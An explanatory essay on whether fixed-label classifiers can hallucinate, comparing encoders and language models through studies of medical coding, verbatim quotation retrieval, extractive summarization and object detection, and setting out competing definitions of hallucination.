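# Do classifier models hallucinate? Fabrication, error and confidence when outputs are fixed labels or probabilities

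## What classifiers and generative models output

A classifier is a model that maps an input to one or more labels from a list its builders fixed in advance. Examples include spam filters and programs that assign diagnosis codes to doctors' notes. A generative model composes its output piece by piece, as a chatbot does when it writes a reply. "Hallucination" usually means output that looks plausible but is false, or that has no support in the material the model had to work from, such as an invented court case or a quotation nobody said. Advocates of classifiers often say that classifiers "cannot hallucinate" because they can only return labels from their list. Whether this is true depends partly on what "hallucinate" means and partly on what a classifier does with an input that gives it no basis for choosing a label.

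Suppose an online shop sorts customer messages with a classifier that has four labels: billing, delivery, returns and account access. Someone asks whether the shop hires students over the summer. None of the labels fits, but the classifier still returns one, say account access, and the message goes to the team that resets passwords. The output amounts to a claim that the message is about account access, which nothing in the message supports. However, the classifier has not made anything up in the way a chatbot makes up a court case, because the label and the team behind it both exist.

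### From a message to four probabilities

Text classifiers like this one usually use an encoder, a network such as Google's BERT that turns a whole text into vectors (lists of numbers). Software first cuts the message into tokens (words or pieces of words). The encoder then computes a vector for the message, and can use the words on both sides of each token to do so. A classification layer on top holds one row of learned weights per label, and multiplying the vector by these rows gives four scores. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) writes the full calculation as softmax(Wh), where h is the encoder's vector and W is the table of weights. Training on labelled examples adjusts the encoder and the weights together to raise the probability of the correct label.

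Softmax is the step that turns scores into probabilities. With scores z₁ to z₄, the probability of label i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + exp(z₄))

A classifier might score an ordinary message about a double charge 2 for billing, 1 for returns, 0 for delivery and −1 for account access. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 11.48. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.

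The four probabilities always add up to one. They also depend only on the gaps between the scores, so subtracting 5 from each score, to give −3, −4, −5 and −6, leaves the probabilities unchanged. The output of a softmax layer therefore cannot show that every label fits badly. The closest it comes is 0.25 for each label, which is also the output for a message that fits all four labels equally well.

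Designers who want a message to be able to carry several labels, or none, use the sigmoid function, which treats each score on its own:

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zᵢ))

The scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 now give 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, which need not add up to a fixed total. The scores from −3 down to −6 all give 0.05 or less, so a rule such as "attach every label above 0.5" would attach none. A sigmoid layer can indicate that no label fits, but it will do so for the summer-job enquiry only if the network gives every label a low score, which the formula does not guarantee.

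### The same job done by writing

A decoder is a network that predicts the next token from the tokens before it, and most chatbots are decoders. To sort messages with one, the shop would put the message into a prompt together with the four labels and an instruction to reply with one of them. The decoder then computes a softmax over its entire vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of tokens. Software selects one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until the network produces a marker that ends the reply. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, write the probability of a whole reply as the product of these steps:

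P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the reply.

Each decoding step is itself a classification over a fixed vocabulary. Unlike the shop's classifier, the decoder adds each selected token to the input for the next step, so it can produce practically any string. Given the summer-job enquiry, it might reply "account access". It might also reply "recruitment", which is an out-of-set output because that label is not on the list. Or it might commit fabrication by adding the email address of a hiring manager who does not exist.

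Practitioners use both methods for the same tasks. In *Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,000 employee reviews by whether the reviewer worked remotely, did not, or did not mention it. They gave RoBERTa, a refinement of BERT, a new output layer and trained it on the reviews, and they prompted ten decoders to do the same job. RoBERTa scored 83.8 out of 100 on weighted F1, which combines precision and recall. The best decoder, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 87.6 with its best prompt, while one of the weaker decoders scored below 50 with some prompts. Encoders are still widely used. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reports that BERT's base version had 90 million downloads in March 2025.

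### Four meanings of "non-generative"

People who call a classifier "non-generative" may be referring to its architecture, its training objective, its set of permitted outputs or the number of steps it takes to produce one. These often go together, so one word seems to cover them, but a classifier can be non-generative in one of these respects and not in another.

Encoders and decoders differ less in architecture than their reputations suggest. Weller and colleagues trained matched pairs of networks, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same data with the same recipe. The encoder in each pair used text on both sides of a token and learned to fill in hidden words, while the decoder used only earlier text and learned to predict the next word. These two differences alone made the encoders better at classifying. An encoder with 400 million parameters beat a 1-billion-parameter decoder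 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, even after the decoder had further training on the encoder's task. Yet architecture does not determine the kind of output a model produces. In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) restricted BERT to working left to right and had it write image captions.

A discriminative objective fits P(y | X), the probability of label y given text X. A generative objective fits P(X, y), the probability of text and label together, which requires a model of the text itself. A classifier can be trained with either. In one set-up that Kasa and colleagues tested, a decoder classifies a text without generating any. To sort a message for the shop, it would put "billing" in front of the message and compute how probable the message is after that label. It would then do the same for the other three labels and return the one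 that made the message most probable, which takes four passes through the network. The summer-job enquiry would get a label here too, because the decoder returns the label with the highest probability even when all four are tiny. This approach is useful when labelled data is scarce. With 12-layer networks and few examples, generative classifiers beat the encoder, whereas with one-layer networks and plenty of examples, the encoder did better.

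Whether the output set is closed depends on which outputs the system permits, and software can also close it for a decoder. Before each selection, the software removes every token that does not begin or continue a permitted label, so the decoder can no longer output "recruitment". Kasa and colleagues did something similar with a masked language model, an encoder that fills in blanks. They added "The label is" and a blank to the text, and allowed only label words in the blank. Naming the four labels in a prompt makes them likely but does not rule out other outputs. Decision models, which take a question with a closed list of answers and return a probability for each, have a closed output set whatever network computes the probabilities.

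A decoder restricted to the listed labels may still need two or more steps to generate "account access". If the label follows the text and is a single token, one pass is enough. Kasa and colleagues also tested this variant.

| System | Architecture | Training objective | Output set | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with a classification layer | encoder | discriminative | closed | one |
| Masked model filling a blank from a list | encoder | pseudo-generative | closed | one |
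| Decoder comparing the text's probability under each label | decoder | generative | closed | one pass per label |
| Prompted decoder, restricted to the list | decoder | generative | closed | token by token |
| Prompted decoder, unrestricted | decoder | generative | open | token by token |
| BERT adapted to write captions | encoder, working left to right | generative | open | token by token |

A closed output set is enough to guarantee that a system never invents a label, whether the system is a decoder restricted to that set or an encoder with a classification layer.

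### How "hallucination" became a name for errors

Researchers first used the word "hallucination" for something they wanted. Mjolsness (1986), in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, tried to build a network to turn a noisy fingerprint into a clean one, and titled one chapter "Stripe Hallucination". Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, enlarged face pictures from as little as 12 by 16 pixels to 96 by 128 and described the extra pixels as "in effect, hallucinated". Their algorithm compared each part of the small picture with the same part of its training faces, found the closest match and used that face's detail as a guide. It restored eyebrows and lips although, as they noted, the input held little evidence for them. On other photographs, mostly outdoor scenes, it did worse than ordinary interpolation. Baker and Kanade described the matching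 step as a recognition decision, so this early form of hallucination included a forced choice among stored examples.

The word "hallucination" later came to mean an error. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) applied it to captions that mention an object absent from the picture, such as a bench under a woman talking on the phone. Depending on the model, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions on their main test set mentioned such an object. They named two likely causes, misclassifying objects in the picture and relying too much on which words usually go together. In one case, a caption for a picture of a plate of broccoli mentioned a fork that wasn't there. A classifier using only the image did not include a fork among its predictions, but a language model using the preceding words ranked "fork" first. The captioning models that hallucinated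 more made mistakes more like the language model's.

Dai and colleagues extend the term "hallucination" to object detection, where a model attaches labels from a fixed list to regions of a picture. So by 2022 some researchers already used the term for systems with closed output sets, though that doesn't settle whether the term is appropriate there.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counted a text summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the source document. Annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. Some unsupported details were true. One summary correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never gave the year.

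*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world, and treats hallucination as the opposite of faithfulness. It calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source. For example, a summary might date the approval of an Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the source article dates it to 2019. It calls a hallucination extrinsic if it adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

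*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two terms but measures extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data. If training ended in September 2023 and the model gives Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, the answer is out of date but not a hallucination. If a document places the 2024 Games on Mars and the model answers "Paris" when asked what the document says, the answer is a hallucination even though the Games were in Paris. Agnimo and colleagues adopted this scheme in 2026. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) does not make this distinction and describes hallucination as stating incorrect "facts" with high confidence. A table of definitions in *AI Hallucinations* (2024) includes several from 2019 and 2020 that require the text to be fluent, a condition that makes no sense for a label.

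Some labels can be checked against the input text alone. For example, whether a message concerns billing depends only on the message. But Kostina and colleagues also had their models mark 214 news articles as fake or real, and the correct label there depends on events outside the article. A label can be consistent with everything in the text and still be wrong, so any formal definition of hallucination for labels must specify what they are checked against.

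### Confidence, abstention and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the labels it gives a probability of 80% are correct. Calibration is a property of many predictions together, so one wrong label at 80% does not show that a classifier is miscalibrated.

A system abstains when it returns no label because the top probability falls below a threshold, or when it chooses an answer such as "none of these" or "I don't know". Such an option can matter a lot, since "not mentioned" was the right answer for 349 of the 1,000 reviews that Kostina and colleagues sorted. Bang and colleagues point out that abstaining prevents hallucinated content but adds no knowledge.

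An out-of-distribution input is unlike the training data. This includes inputs for which no available label is right. The summer-job enquiry is out of distribution for the shop's classifier, much as an outdoor scene was for Baker and Kanade's face algorithm.

### Three views of the mislabelled enquiry

One view is that a classifier with a fixed set of outputs cannot hallucinate, because hallucinating means producing something that does not exist. The shop's classifier can only choose labels from its list, and "account access" is on that list. On this view, sending the enquiry to the wrong desk was an error rather than a hallucination, and the shop can count such errors by checking a sample of labels.

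Others hold that a classifier hallucinates whenever it asserts something the input does not support. On this view, a confident "account access" label has no more basis in the enquiry than the bench had in the photograph. Calibration and abstention therefore matter a great deal, since a classifier that returned a low probability, or no label, would have asserted little or nothing.

The remaining position is that "hallucination" should not be used for classifiers at all. Statistics and machine learning already have names for what may have gone wrong at the shop: misclassification, poor calibration or an out-of-distribution input. Each has a different remedy, and someone told only that the classifier "hallucinated" would not know whether to collect more training data, adjust the probabilities or add a fifth label.

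## The view that a fixed output set rules hallucination out

The claim that classifiers cannot hallucinate often comes from people who build them or recommend them over language models. William Nadolski, a data scientist at the software company SAS, made it in December 2025 about GLiNER, an encoder that picks out the names of people, drugs, places and other things in a text. A language model doing this job can return names that do not occur in the text. With GLiNER, Nadolski wrote, "there is no risk of hallucination". GLiNER returns the matching words, their position in the text and a confidence score, and it gives the same answer for the same text every time. Nadolski attributes these advantages to GLiNER being discriminative rather than generative. Repeatability does make errors easier to trace, but it does not make the answers correct.

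GLiNER's users write the labels themselves, so the list is fixed before the model reads a text but not before training. *GLiNER2* (Zaratiana, Pasternak and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that also sorts whole documents. An encoder takes the labels and the text as one input and turns both into vectors. A stretch of text gets a label if its vector is close enough to the label's. In one example, the text says that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, announced new products in Cupertino. Asked for companies, people, locations and products, GLiNER2 returns "Apple Inc.", "Tim Cook" and "Cupertino", and nothing under products. On a test with texts from five specialist fields, it had an average F1 of 0.590, against 0.599 for GPT-4o, a far larger language model. Neither score is high. GLiNER2 missed many names or gave them the wrong label or boundaries, although every name it returned came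 from the text.

Ultralytics, which makes the YOLO object detectors, draws the same line for images in its glossary entry *Hallucination (in LLMs)*. These detectors mark objects in a picture and give each one a label from a fixed set. If a detector labels a car as a truck, the entry treats that as a classification error and reserves "hallucination" for false content that a generative model creates. It also suggests passing the detector's list of objects to a language model, so that the language model mentions nothing else. This could have kept the bench out of the caption that Rohrbach and colleagues described, provided the detector did not report a bench too. Ultralytics calls the list "verified", but it comes straight from the detector with no separate check. If the detector reports an object that isn't there, a language model that follows the list will mention it.

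The title of *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) includes the phrase "hallucination-free". The paper is about VerbatimRAG, a system that answers questions from a collection of documents. Most such systems search for relevant passages and then have a language model write an answer from them, so the model can add things that aren't in them. VerbatimRAG also searches, but it answers only with passages copied word for word from the documents it finds.

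### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee behind these claims can be stated exactly. Let Y(x) be the set of outputs that a system permits for an input x. Then, for every input x,

P(y | x) = 0 for every y that is not in Y(x).

For the online shop's classifier, Y(x) is the same four labels for every message. For a system that selects quotations, Y(x) depends on the source and contains every unbroken stretch of it. A passage of n tokens has n(n + 1)/2 such stretches, so a 500-token passage has 125,250 possible outputs. All of them occur in the passage, so the system cannot return an invented quotation.

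This guarantee does not depend on what the network has learned. In a span selector (a system that picks stretches of text), the network only produces numbers for positions in the source, and ordinary code copies the characters at the chosen positions. Even an untrained network with random weights would return verbatim text, though the stretches would be random. The guarantee also holds for inputs unlike anything in the training data, where most other properties of a neural network become doubtful. Its defenders are therefore right that it differs in kind from a low error rate.

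However, the formula places no condition on how the system divides probability among the permitted outputs. If GLiNER tagged "Cupertino" as a person, the word would be in the text and the label would be on the list, but together they would make a false statement. The guarantee also depends on the list, which may be out of date, and software must enforce it because an instruction in a prompt is not enough.

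### When language models copy

In *SEER*, Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost (2025) gave language models single sentences from podcasts and recorded monologues and asked them to copy out the words that expressed emotion, with nothing to enforce the copying. Ignoring punctuation and capitalization, they counted an answer as hallucinated if it did not appear word for word in the sentence.

With a plain prompt, 16.3% of the text spans that Phi-4-mini returned were not in the sentence, compared with 15.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 12.3% for Llama 3.2 3B. These were the highest rates among the study's 14 models, all openly available and with at most 72 billion parameters. The Qwen models had the lowest rates. In another version of the task, models had to reproduce the whole sentence with markers around the emotional words. The study ran that version only on models with at least 14 billion parameters,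 and their rates stayed at or below 5%.

A single spoken sentence is about as easy to copy from as any source could be, so 16.3% is a poor result. But it is an upper limit on invention, because the measure counts a dropped "the" the same as a phrase the speaker never used. The figure also comes from small models, and the much larger ones behind commercial chatbots may copy more accurately.

A span selector would score zero on this measure because it can only return words from the passage, but it could still make other mistakes seen in the same experiment. When Sampath and colleagues used passages of five sentences, models marked evidence of emotion in up to half of the neutral sentences. Some models also copied too little. Where the annotators had marked the whole of "I would like to state my utter disgust", a model might return only "disgust". With one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B reduced the evidence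 to a single keyword in 53.6% of the passages where this could happen.

### Invented medical codes

Medical coding gives a clearer measure of fabrication, because anyone can check whether a code is on the official list. Hospitals translate diagnoses into codes, mainly for billing and statistics. The American list, ICD-10-CM, has more than 70,000 diagnosis codes.

In December 2023, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, gave four language models the official descriptions of medical codes and asked for the matching codes. GPT-4 did best, returning the right code for 33.9% of 15,950 ICD-10-CM descriptions. Of its wrong answers, 18.5% were codes that do not exist, or about 12% of all its answers. For Google's Gemini Pro, invented codes made up 37.4% of wrong answers and about 36% of all answers. Soroush and colleagues partly attribute the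 invented codes to tokenization, which splits a code into pieces regardless of what its digits mean.

These models are now three years old, and the test used no patient records. The breakdown of errors is still useful because more than four fifths of GPT-4's wrong answers were real codes for a different description. Some were close to correct. *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024), a press release from Mount Sinai, the hospital system that ran the study, gives an example from an older list of diagnosis codes. Given "nodular prostate without urinary obstruction", GPT-4 returned the code for "nodular prostate". Restricting GPT-4 to a closed list would have blocked the invented codes but not this error.

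Newer models still invent codes when they work from memory. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 label hospital discharge summaries with codes from SNOMED CT, a list of clinical concepts more detailed than the billing codes. Between 10.9% and 19.3% of the codes they returned did not exist in the current American edition. When each distinct code was counted once, the range was 19.5% to 55.0%, because the models repeated few of the codes they invented. The models invented codes even for phrases that had a valid one. In one set-up they received the exact phrases to be coded, and the reference answers contained a valid code for each of the 100 phrases that most often led to invented codes. Many of these phrases were abbreviations from blood tests, such as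 MCV.

Some of these codes were real but came from the wrong list. GPT-5.2 sometimes returned codes from LOINC, a separate list for laboratory tests, and a few of them were correct for the test in question. Any LOINC code was still an out-of-set output, because the task called for SNOMED CT. Most of the invented codes were easy to catch. A SNOMED CT code ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits, and in most set-ups more than 99% of the invented codes had the wrong one. A hospital could reject these by recalculating the check digit, or it could look up every code and delete those not on the list.

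This weakens the case for classifiers somewhat. A language model followed by a lookup offers the same guarantee as an encoder with a fixed list, although deleting an invented code does not supply the right one. Born and colleagues also had the models choose from a shortlist of five codes that a search had found for each phrase. Invented codes almost disappeared, with none from GPT-5.2 and one from each Claude model. But Opus's F1 was only 22.6%, against 61.2% when it identified the phrases and supplied codes from memory. A shortlist cannot help when the search has missed the right code. Other tests with search results have gone better. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, 28 of 33 language models scored above 0.8 on F1 with search results in the prompt, and most invented almost no codes, although in some cases a model chose a code for an unintelligible expression.

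Born and colleagues compared the language models with systems that can only return codes from a fixed list. These systems all had a hallucination rate of zero, but their accuracy varied widely. KIRI, an open-source dictionary-based system, had an F1 of 77.6%. Amazon's Comprehend Medical had an F1 of 0.25% when only its first choice counted and 22.4% when any of its first five did. Its first choice was often a broader or narrower version of the right concept, such as "adverse reaction" instead of "adverse reaction to drug". Its list was also outdated, and about 3.5% of the codes it returned had been retired from SNOMED CT.

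These accuracy figures need some caution because Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing product, and they used a commercial language-processing engine to redo the reference answers. They acknowledge that this favours their own system, and it may well have lowered the scores of systems that divide up phrases differently. The rates of invention are more reliable, because whether a code exists does not depend on the reference answers. Even with a generous allowance for bias, a system that never invented a code did far worse on its first choices than Claude Opus 4.6, which invented about one in nine.

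### Encoders and language models as coders

KIRI is not an encoder, so the most important comparison for classifiers comes from studies of PLM-ICD, a standard encoder for diagnosis codes. PLM-ICD processes a patient's record in chunks, scores each code on the list by weighing the chunks separately for that code, and outputs the codes that score above a threshold.

Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, tested PLM-ICD against language models on 150 discharge summaries, chosen so that rare codes would be well represented. They gave the language models tools for searching the official coding manuals. The software rejected any code that had not appeared in an earlier search, so the language models, like PLM-ICD, could not submit an invented code. In a further test, the language models worked from memory, without tools.

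| System | Can it return an invented code? | F1, common codes | F1, rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD (encoder) | no | 0.656 | 0.227 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search tools | no | 0.577 | 0.354 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 from memory | yes | 0.498 | 0.182 |

PLM-ICD was the best system on codes that appeared more than 1,000 times in its training data. On codes that appeared 100 times or fewer, its score was about two thirds lower. The encoder can output any code on its list, but it has little basis for choosing one that appeared only a few times in training. CodeSeeker, which takes Claude Opus 4.6 through a fixed series of steps, had the best score on rare codes, 0.560. The tools nearly doubled Opus's score on rare codes, but the ban on invented codes may not be the reason, because the tools also gave the model information about which codes exist and what they mean.

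Restricting the language models to a closed set of codes ruled out invented codes, but Yock and colleagues found that only 36% to 56% of the codes submitted were correct, depending on the model. Of the wrong codes, 74% to 95% were ones whose full official entry the model had looked up before submitting them, which Yock and colleagues call errors of judgement. The true error rate may be lower, because reference answers in this field are imperfect and some include conditions that the record never mentions.

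The kind of document also matters. Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues (2025), in *Code Like Humans*, trained PLM-ICD and tested it on several kinds of hospital document. Its F1 was 0.55 on discharge summaries, 0.26 on nutrition notes and 0.15 on radiology reports. Yuan, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, likewise found that PLM-ICD, which was designed for hospital inpatients, did much worse on their own test. It scored 24.8, against 35.8 for the language model Mistral Large, although many of its wrong codes were closely related to the right ones. PLM-ICD could not have invented a code in any of these tests, but a hospital that knew only this could not tell that the radiology results were so much worse.

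In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had small language models write codes as text and used software to discard malformed or invalid codes before scoring. On the full list of an older coding system, PLM-ICD had an F1 of 59.7. Qwen3-4B, prompted without examples, had an F1 of 3.0 because it found only 1.6% of the correct codes. Further training on coded records made such models competitive. The software removed invented codes both before and after that training, so the improvement must have come from choosing better among real codes.

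### Quotations that do not answer the question

VerbatimRAG offers a test of the guarantee for quotations. Recski and colleagues applied it to more than 114,000 research papers in computational linguistics. A search finds passages that might answer a query, and an extraction model then selects the relevant words in each passage. Their best extraction model was a 150-million-parameter version of the encoder ModernBERT. It processes the query and passage together and estimates the probability that each token is part of the evidence. The software keeps tokens with a probability above 0.2, drops very short fragments and joins neighbouring ones.

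To measure how well this works, Recski and colleagues took 20 queries that a language model had written and the five passages that the search ranked highest for each. They read all 100 pairs and marked the relevant words, finding none in 53 of the passages. The ModernBERT model reached a word-level F1 of 53.6, while GLM-5, the best of the language models they tried, reached 48.7.

A small encoder selected quotations better than much larger language models did, with an F1 of 53.6. All of its quotations were genuine, but about 35% of the words it quoted lay outside the passages that the annotators had marked, and it missed more than half of the words they had marked.

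One query was about the number of downsampled training examples in work on detecting hate speech. The search retrieved a passage with many statistics about a hate speech dataset but nothing about downsampling. The ModernBERT model correctly returned nothing. Several other models returned quotations from the passage anyway, including its tables of dataset sizes. A reader could easily have mistaken one of those sizes for the answer, and the quotation marks would have made it look more trustworthy.

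The ModernBERT model returned nothing for 60 of the 100 passages, more than most models did. Mistral Small, with a prompt that encouraged longer quotations, returned nothing for 35. Since 53 passages contained no evidence, Mistral Small must have quoted from at least 18 of them, and the ModernBERT model must have returned nothing for at least seven passages that did contain evidence.

The search step can also go wrong. A language model had written another query, about the conditions under which two sequences count as equivalent, from a 1991 paper on parsing. The search returned five passages, none of them from that paper. The annotators judged two of the passages relevant, but a user who wanted the 1991 paper's conditions would have received accurate quotations from the wrong papers.

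The five-point lead over GLM-5 is tentative. Recski and colleagues marked the passages themselves and did not measure agreement between annotators. They also tried several thresholds on the same 100 pairs and kept the best, which tends to inflate the score. A version of their encoder with broader training scored 46.3, slightly below the best language models.

Both this encoder and GLiNER2 were trained on data labelled by language models. Qwen 3.6 35B marked the evidence in the roughly 21,000 examples used to train the ModernBERT model, and GPT-4o labelled the training texts for GLiNER2. An encoder trained this way cannot inherit its teacher's tendency to invent text, because it cannot generate text, but it can inherit a tendency to select the wrong passage. Recski and colleagues acknowledge that their models may reproduce their teacher's biases. The ModernBERT encoder did better than Qwen,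 which scored 46.7.

### True sentences in a misleading summary

Even when each quotation is accurate, several of them together can give a false impression. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, studied programs that summarize a news article by selecting sentences or parts of sentences from it. Pairs of annotators checked 1,600 summaries from 16 such programs against the original articles and found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries.

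One article was about an Indian army expedition to remove rubbish from Mount Everest. It said that more than 200 climbers had died trying to climb the mountain and, later, that this was not the first attempt to clean up the trash hikers had left. One program's summary put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash". Every word came from the article, but a reader would conclude that more than 200 people had died collecting rubbish.

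Most of the problems were milder than this. The most common, found in 15.4% of summaries, was a word such as "he" or "that" with nothing in the summary to show what it referred to. For example, if an article reports that Jack eats an orange and John eats an apple, the summary "He eats an apple" is true only of John, but the reader can't tell which of them "he" is. In another 10.7% of summaries, a sentence depended on an adjacent sentence that the program had left out, for example by opening with "but" when there was nothing to contrast with. Annotators judged 4.9% misleading in some other way, for example because the selection was one-sided.

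Far fewer summaries stated something the article did not support. In 3.9% of summaries, a word like "that" referred to the wrong thing, and in 1.1% the program had joined fragments into a false connection, as in the Everest example. Together these make up at most 81 of the 1,600 summaries, or about 5%. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models summarized articles from the same collection in their own words, and about 30% of those summaries made claims that did not follow from the article. The comparison is rough because the studies used different annotators and the summarizers in the earlier one are now old. It still suggests that selecting text prevents most unsupported claims but not all of them.

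The Everest summary also came from an unusual program. It selected fragments smaller than a sentence by comparing them with an existing human-written summary, so it could not summarize a new article. Programs that copy whole sentences in order are less likely to make this error, and the one with the fewest problems just copied the article's first three sentences.

These failures show that the guarantee applies to each piece of an output but not to their combined meaning. The same can happen with labels. In ICD-10-CM, an accident may need one code for the injury, another for its cause and a third for where it happened. A coding system could choose three codes that all exist but together describe an accident that never happened.

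### Can people check the selection?

Defenders of the closed set can accept all of this and still argue that a wrong selection is easy to check. Nadolski's case for GLiNER rests partly on this point, since each name comes with its position in the text and an auditor can go straight there. Recski and colleagues add that checking a language model's answers is tedious, and that users often skip it because people tend to prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. A quotation shortens the work because a reader who doubts it can read the sentences around it, whereas checking a paraphrase may mean searching the whole document for support that might not exist.

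The reply is strong where the source is short and the output points to a place in it. A clerk at the online shop who opens the summer-job enquiry will see within seconds that it is not about account access. Anyone who compares the Everest summary with the article will find the error almost as quickly. The reply is weaker for a code that applies to a whole medical record, because the auditor cannot tell from the code alone where to look.

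Checking can also require expertise. Recski and colleagues do research in the field their documents come from, but they still had to study some passages closely to decide whether a quotation answered the query. Software can do only part of this work. Zhang and colleagues built an automatic checker for summaries made of copied text, and it found 28 of 60 cases in which a word pointed to the wrong thing. Older checkers did worse overall, and some were built on the assumption that copied text is faithful. Invented items are much easier for software to find, since it only has to search the source for a quotation or the official list for a code. A closed set therefore mostly prevents errors that software could have caught anyway, and leaves errors that are more likely to need a human checker.

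Checking what a system has returned also doesn't reveal what it has missed. The ModernBERT model left out more than half of the relevant words, and PLM-ICD was weakest on rare codes. A user who confirms that every quotation is genuine and relevant still won't know whether the best passage is missing. To find out, they would have to read the documents, which is the work the system was supposed to save them.

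## The view that classifiers hallucinate when the input does not support the label

People who think classifiers can hallucinate count any unsupported assertion as a hallucination, whatever its form. If a model returns "saddle" for a photograph of a bicycle with no saddle, the label is as unfounded as a sentence describing the saddle would be. Limiting the model to a fixed set of labels does not prevent this, because "saddle" is in the set.

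In *Hallucination In Object Detection*, Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert (2021) collected 10,000 photographs of bicycles, marked 22 parts on each and noted which parts were missing. They say that an object detector hallucinates when it reports a part that isn't there, even if it places the part where it would normally be. An ordinary image classifier, which drew no boxes and only gave a yes or no for each part, also reported 32% of the missing parts as present. Kayhan and colleagues consider these errors worse than overlooking a part that is present, because an incomplete bicycle may go to a customer, whereas an overlooked part means that a person has to check the bicycle. According to *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), two of three newer detectors still report most of the parts that have been edited out of a picture.

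### Absent objects, unknown objects and weak evidence

Other researchers apply the word to inputs that fit no label. A detector whose only labels are car, van and truck may label a camel as one of the three. The online shop's summer-job enquiry also fits none of the available labels. Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, call confident predictions on such inputs hallucinations. They compare them to errors in computer code that has correct syntax but makes no sense.

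This definition works only if someone knows that no label fits. Wu and colleagues examined the test pictures that earlier studies had used, which were supposed to contain no objects from the known classes. About 13% of the objects that detectors found in them did belong to a known class. Correctly detecting a car in one of these pictures would have counted as a hallucination. Wu and colleagues also write that hallucination can occur on familiar inputs, so they are describing only the case they study.

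Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, defines hallucination more broadly, as treating an output as sufficiently supported when the evidence is weak, absent or unstable. Hintsanen writes about language models but places the failure at the point where the system releases an answer, and says that "the central issue is not generation itself". In one test, Hintsanen gave three older OpenAI models 100 questions with no source text and counted every answer as a hallucination, even if it was true. Without instructions to abstain, all three models answered every question.

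Kayhan and colleagues define hallucination in terms of false claims, whereas Hintsanen defines it in terms of unsupported ones, which may be true by luck. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), which had people mark hallucinations in descriptions of pictures, gives the example of calling a generic tropical beach "a beach in Thailand". Annotators were to mark this as a hallucination even if the beach really was in Thailand, but to accept "a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower stood in the background. The bicycle photographs include a similar case, because Kayhan and colleagues counted hidden parts as missing, and one bicycle had a plastic bag over its saddle. A model that reported a saddle there would have been right about the bicycle, though it could not have seen the saddle.

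Whether a claim has support is usually harder to measure than whether it is true. Hintsanen's measure, the support deficit, is

S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

where A is how often the model gives the same answer when asked three times, P is how similar its answer stays when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's words that come from the source text. The system withholds an answer if S is above 0.55. The shop's classifier always gives the same label for the same message, so A is 1. If it also returned "account access" for a reworded version of the summer-job enquiry, P would be 1 as well. Even with C at zero, S would be only 0.33, and the label would go through. Hintsanen found a similar weakness when two sources contradicted each other. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini often picked one source and stuck to it, and the measure let through unsupported answers to 70% of these questions.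 Consistency is therefore poor evidence of support.

### One definition for all models

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) try to bring the existing definitions together. They begin with a model that has read "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London". When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. The reply is factual but unfaithful to the text, so researchers in different fields might disagree about whether it is a hallucination.

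Liu and colleagues ask anyone who measures hallucination to settle three things in advance. One is the reference world, meaning whatever decides what is true, such as a document, a database or the position on a chessboard. Another is the view, which is the part of that world the model can see. There must also be a conflict policy, which decides which source wins when sources disagree. Together these determine a function T that marks each claim as true, false or unknown. An output y for an input x is a hallucination if

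T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in y.

The definition mentions a language model, but the formula does not require one. Liu and colleagues treat a fixed correct label as a special case, in which T just checks whether the answer is in the set of correct answers. One of their sample questions is whether Black has a checkmate in one move, which has only two possible answers. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark by Liu and several of the same colleagues, applies the definition to chess, grid-based worlds and computer terminals, where software can determine exactly whether each claim is true.

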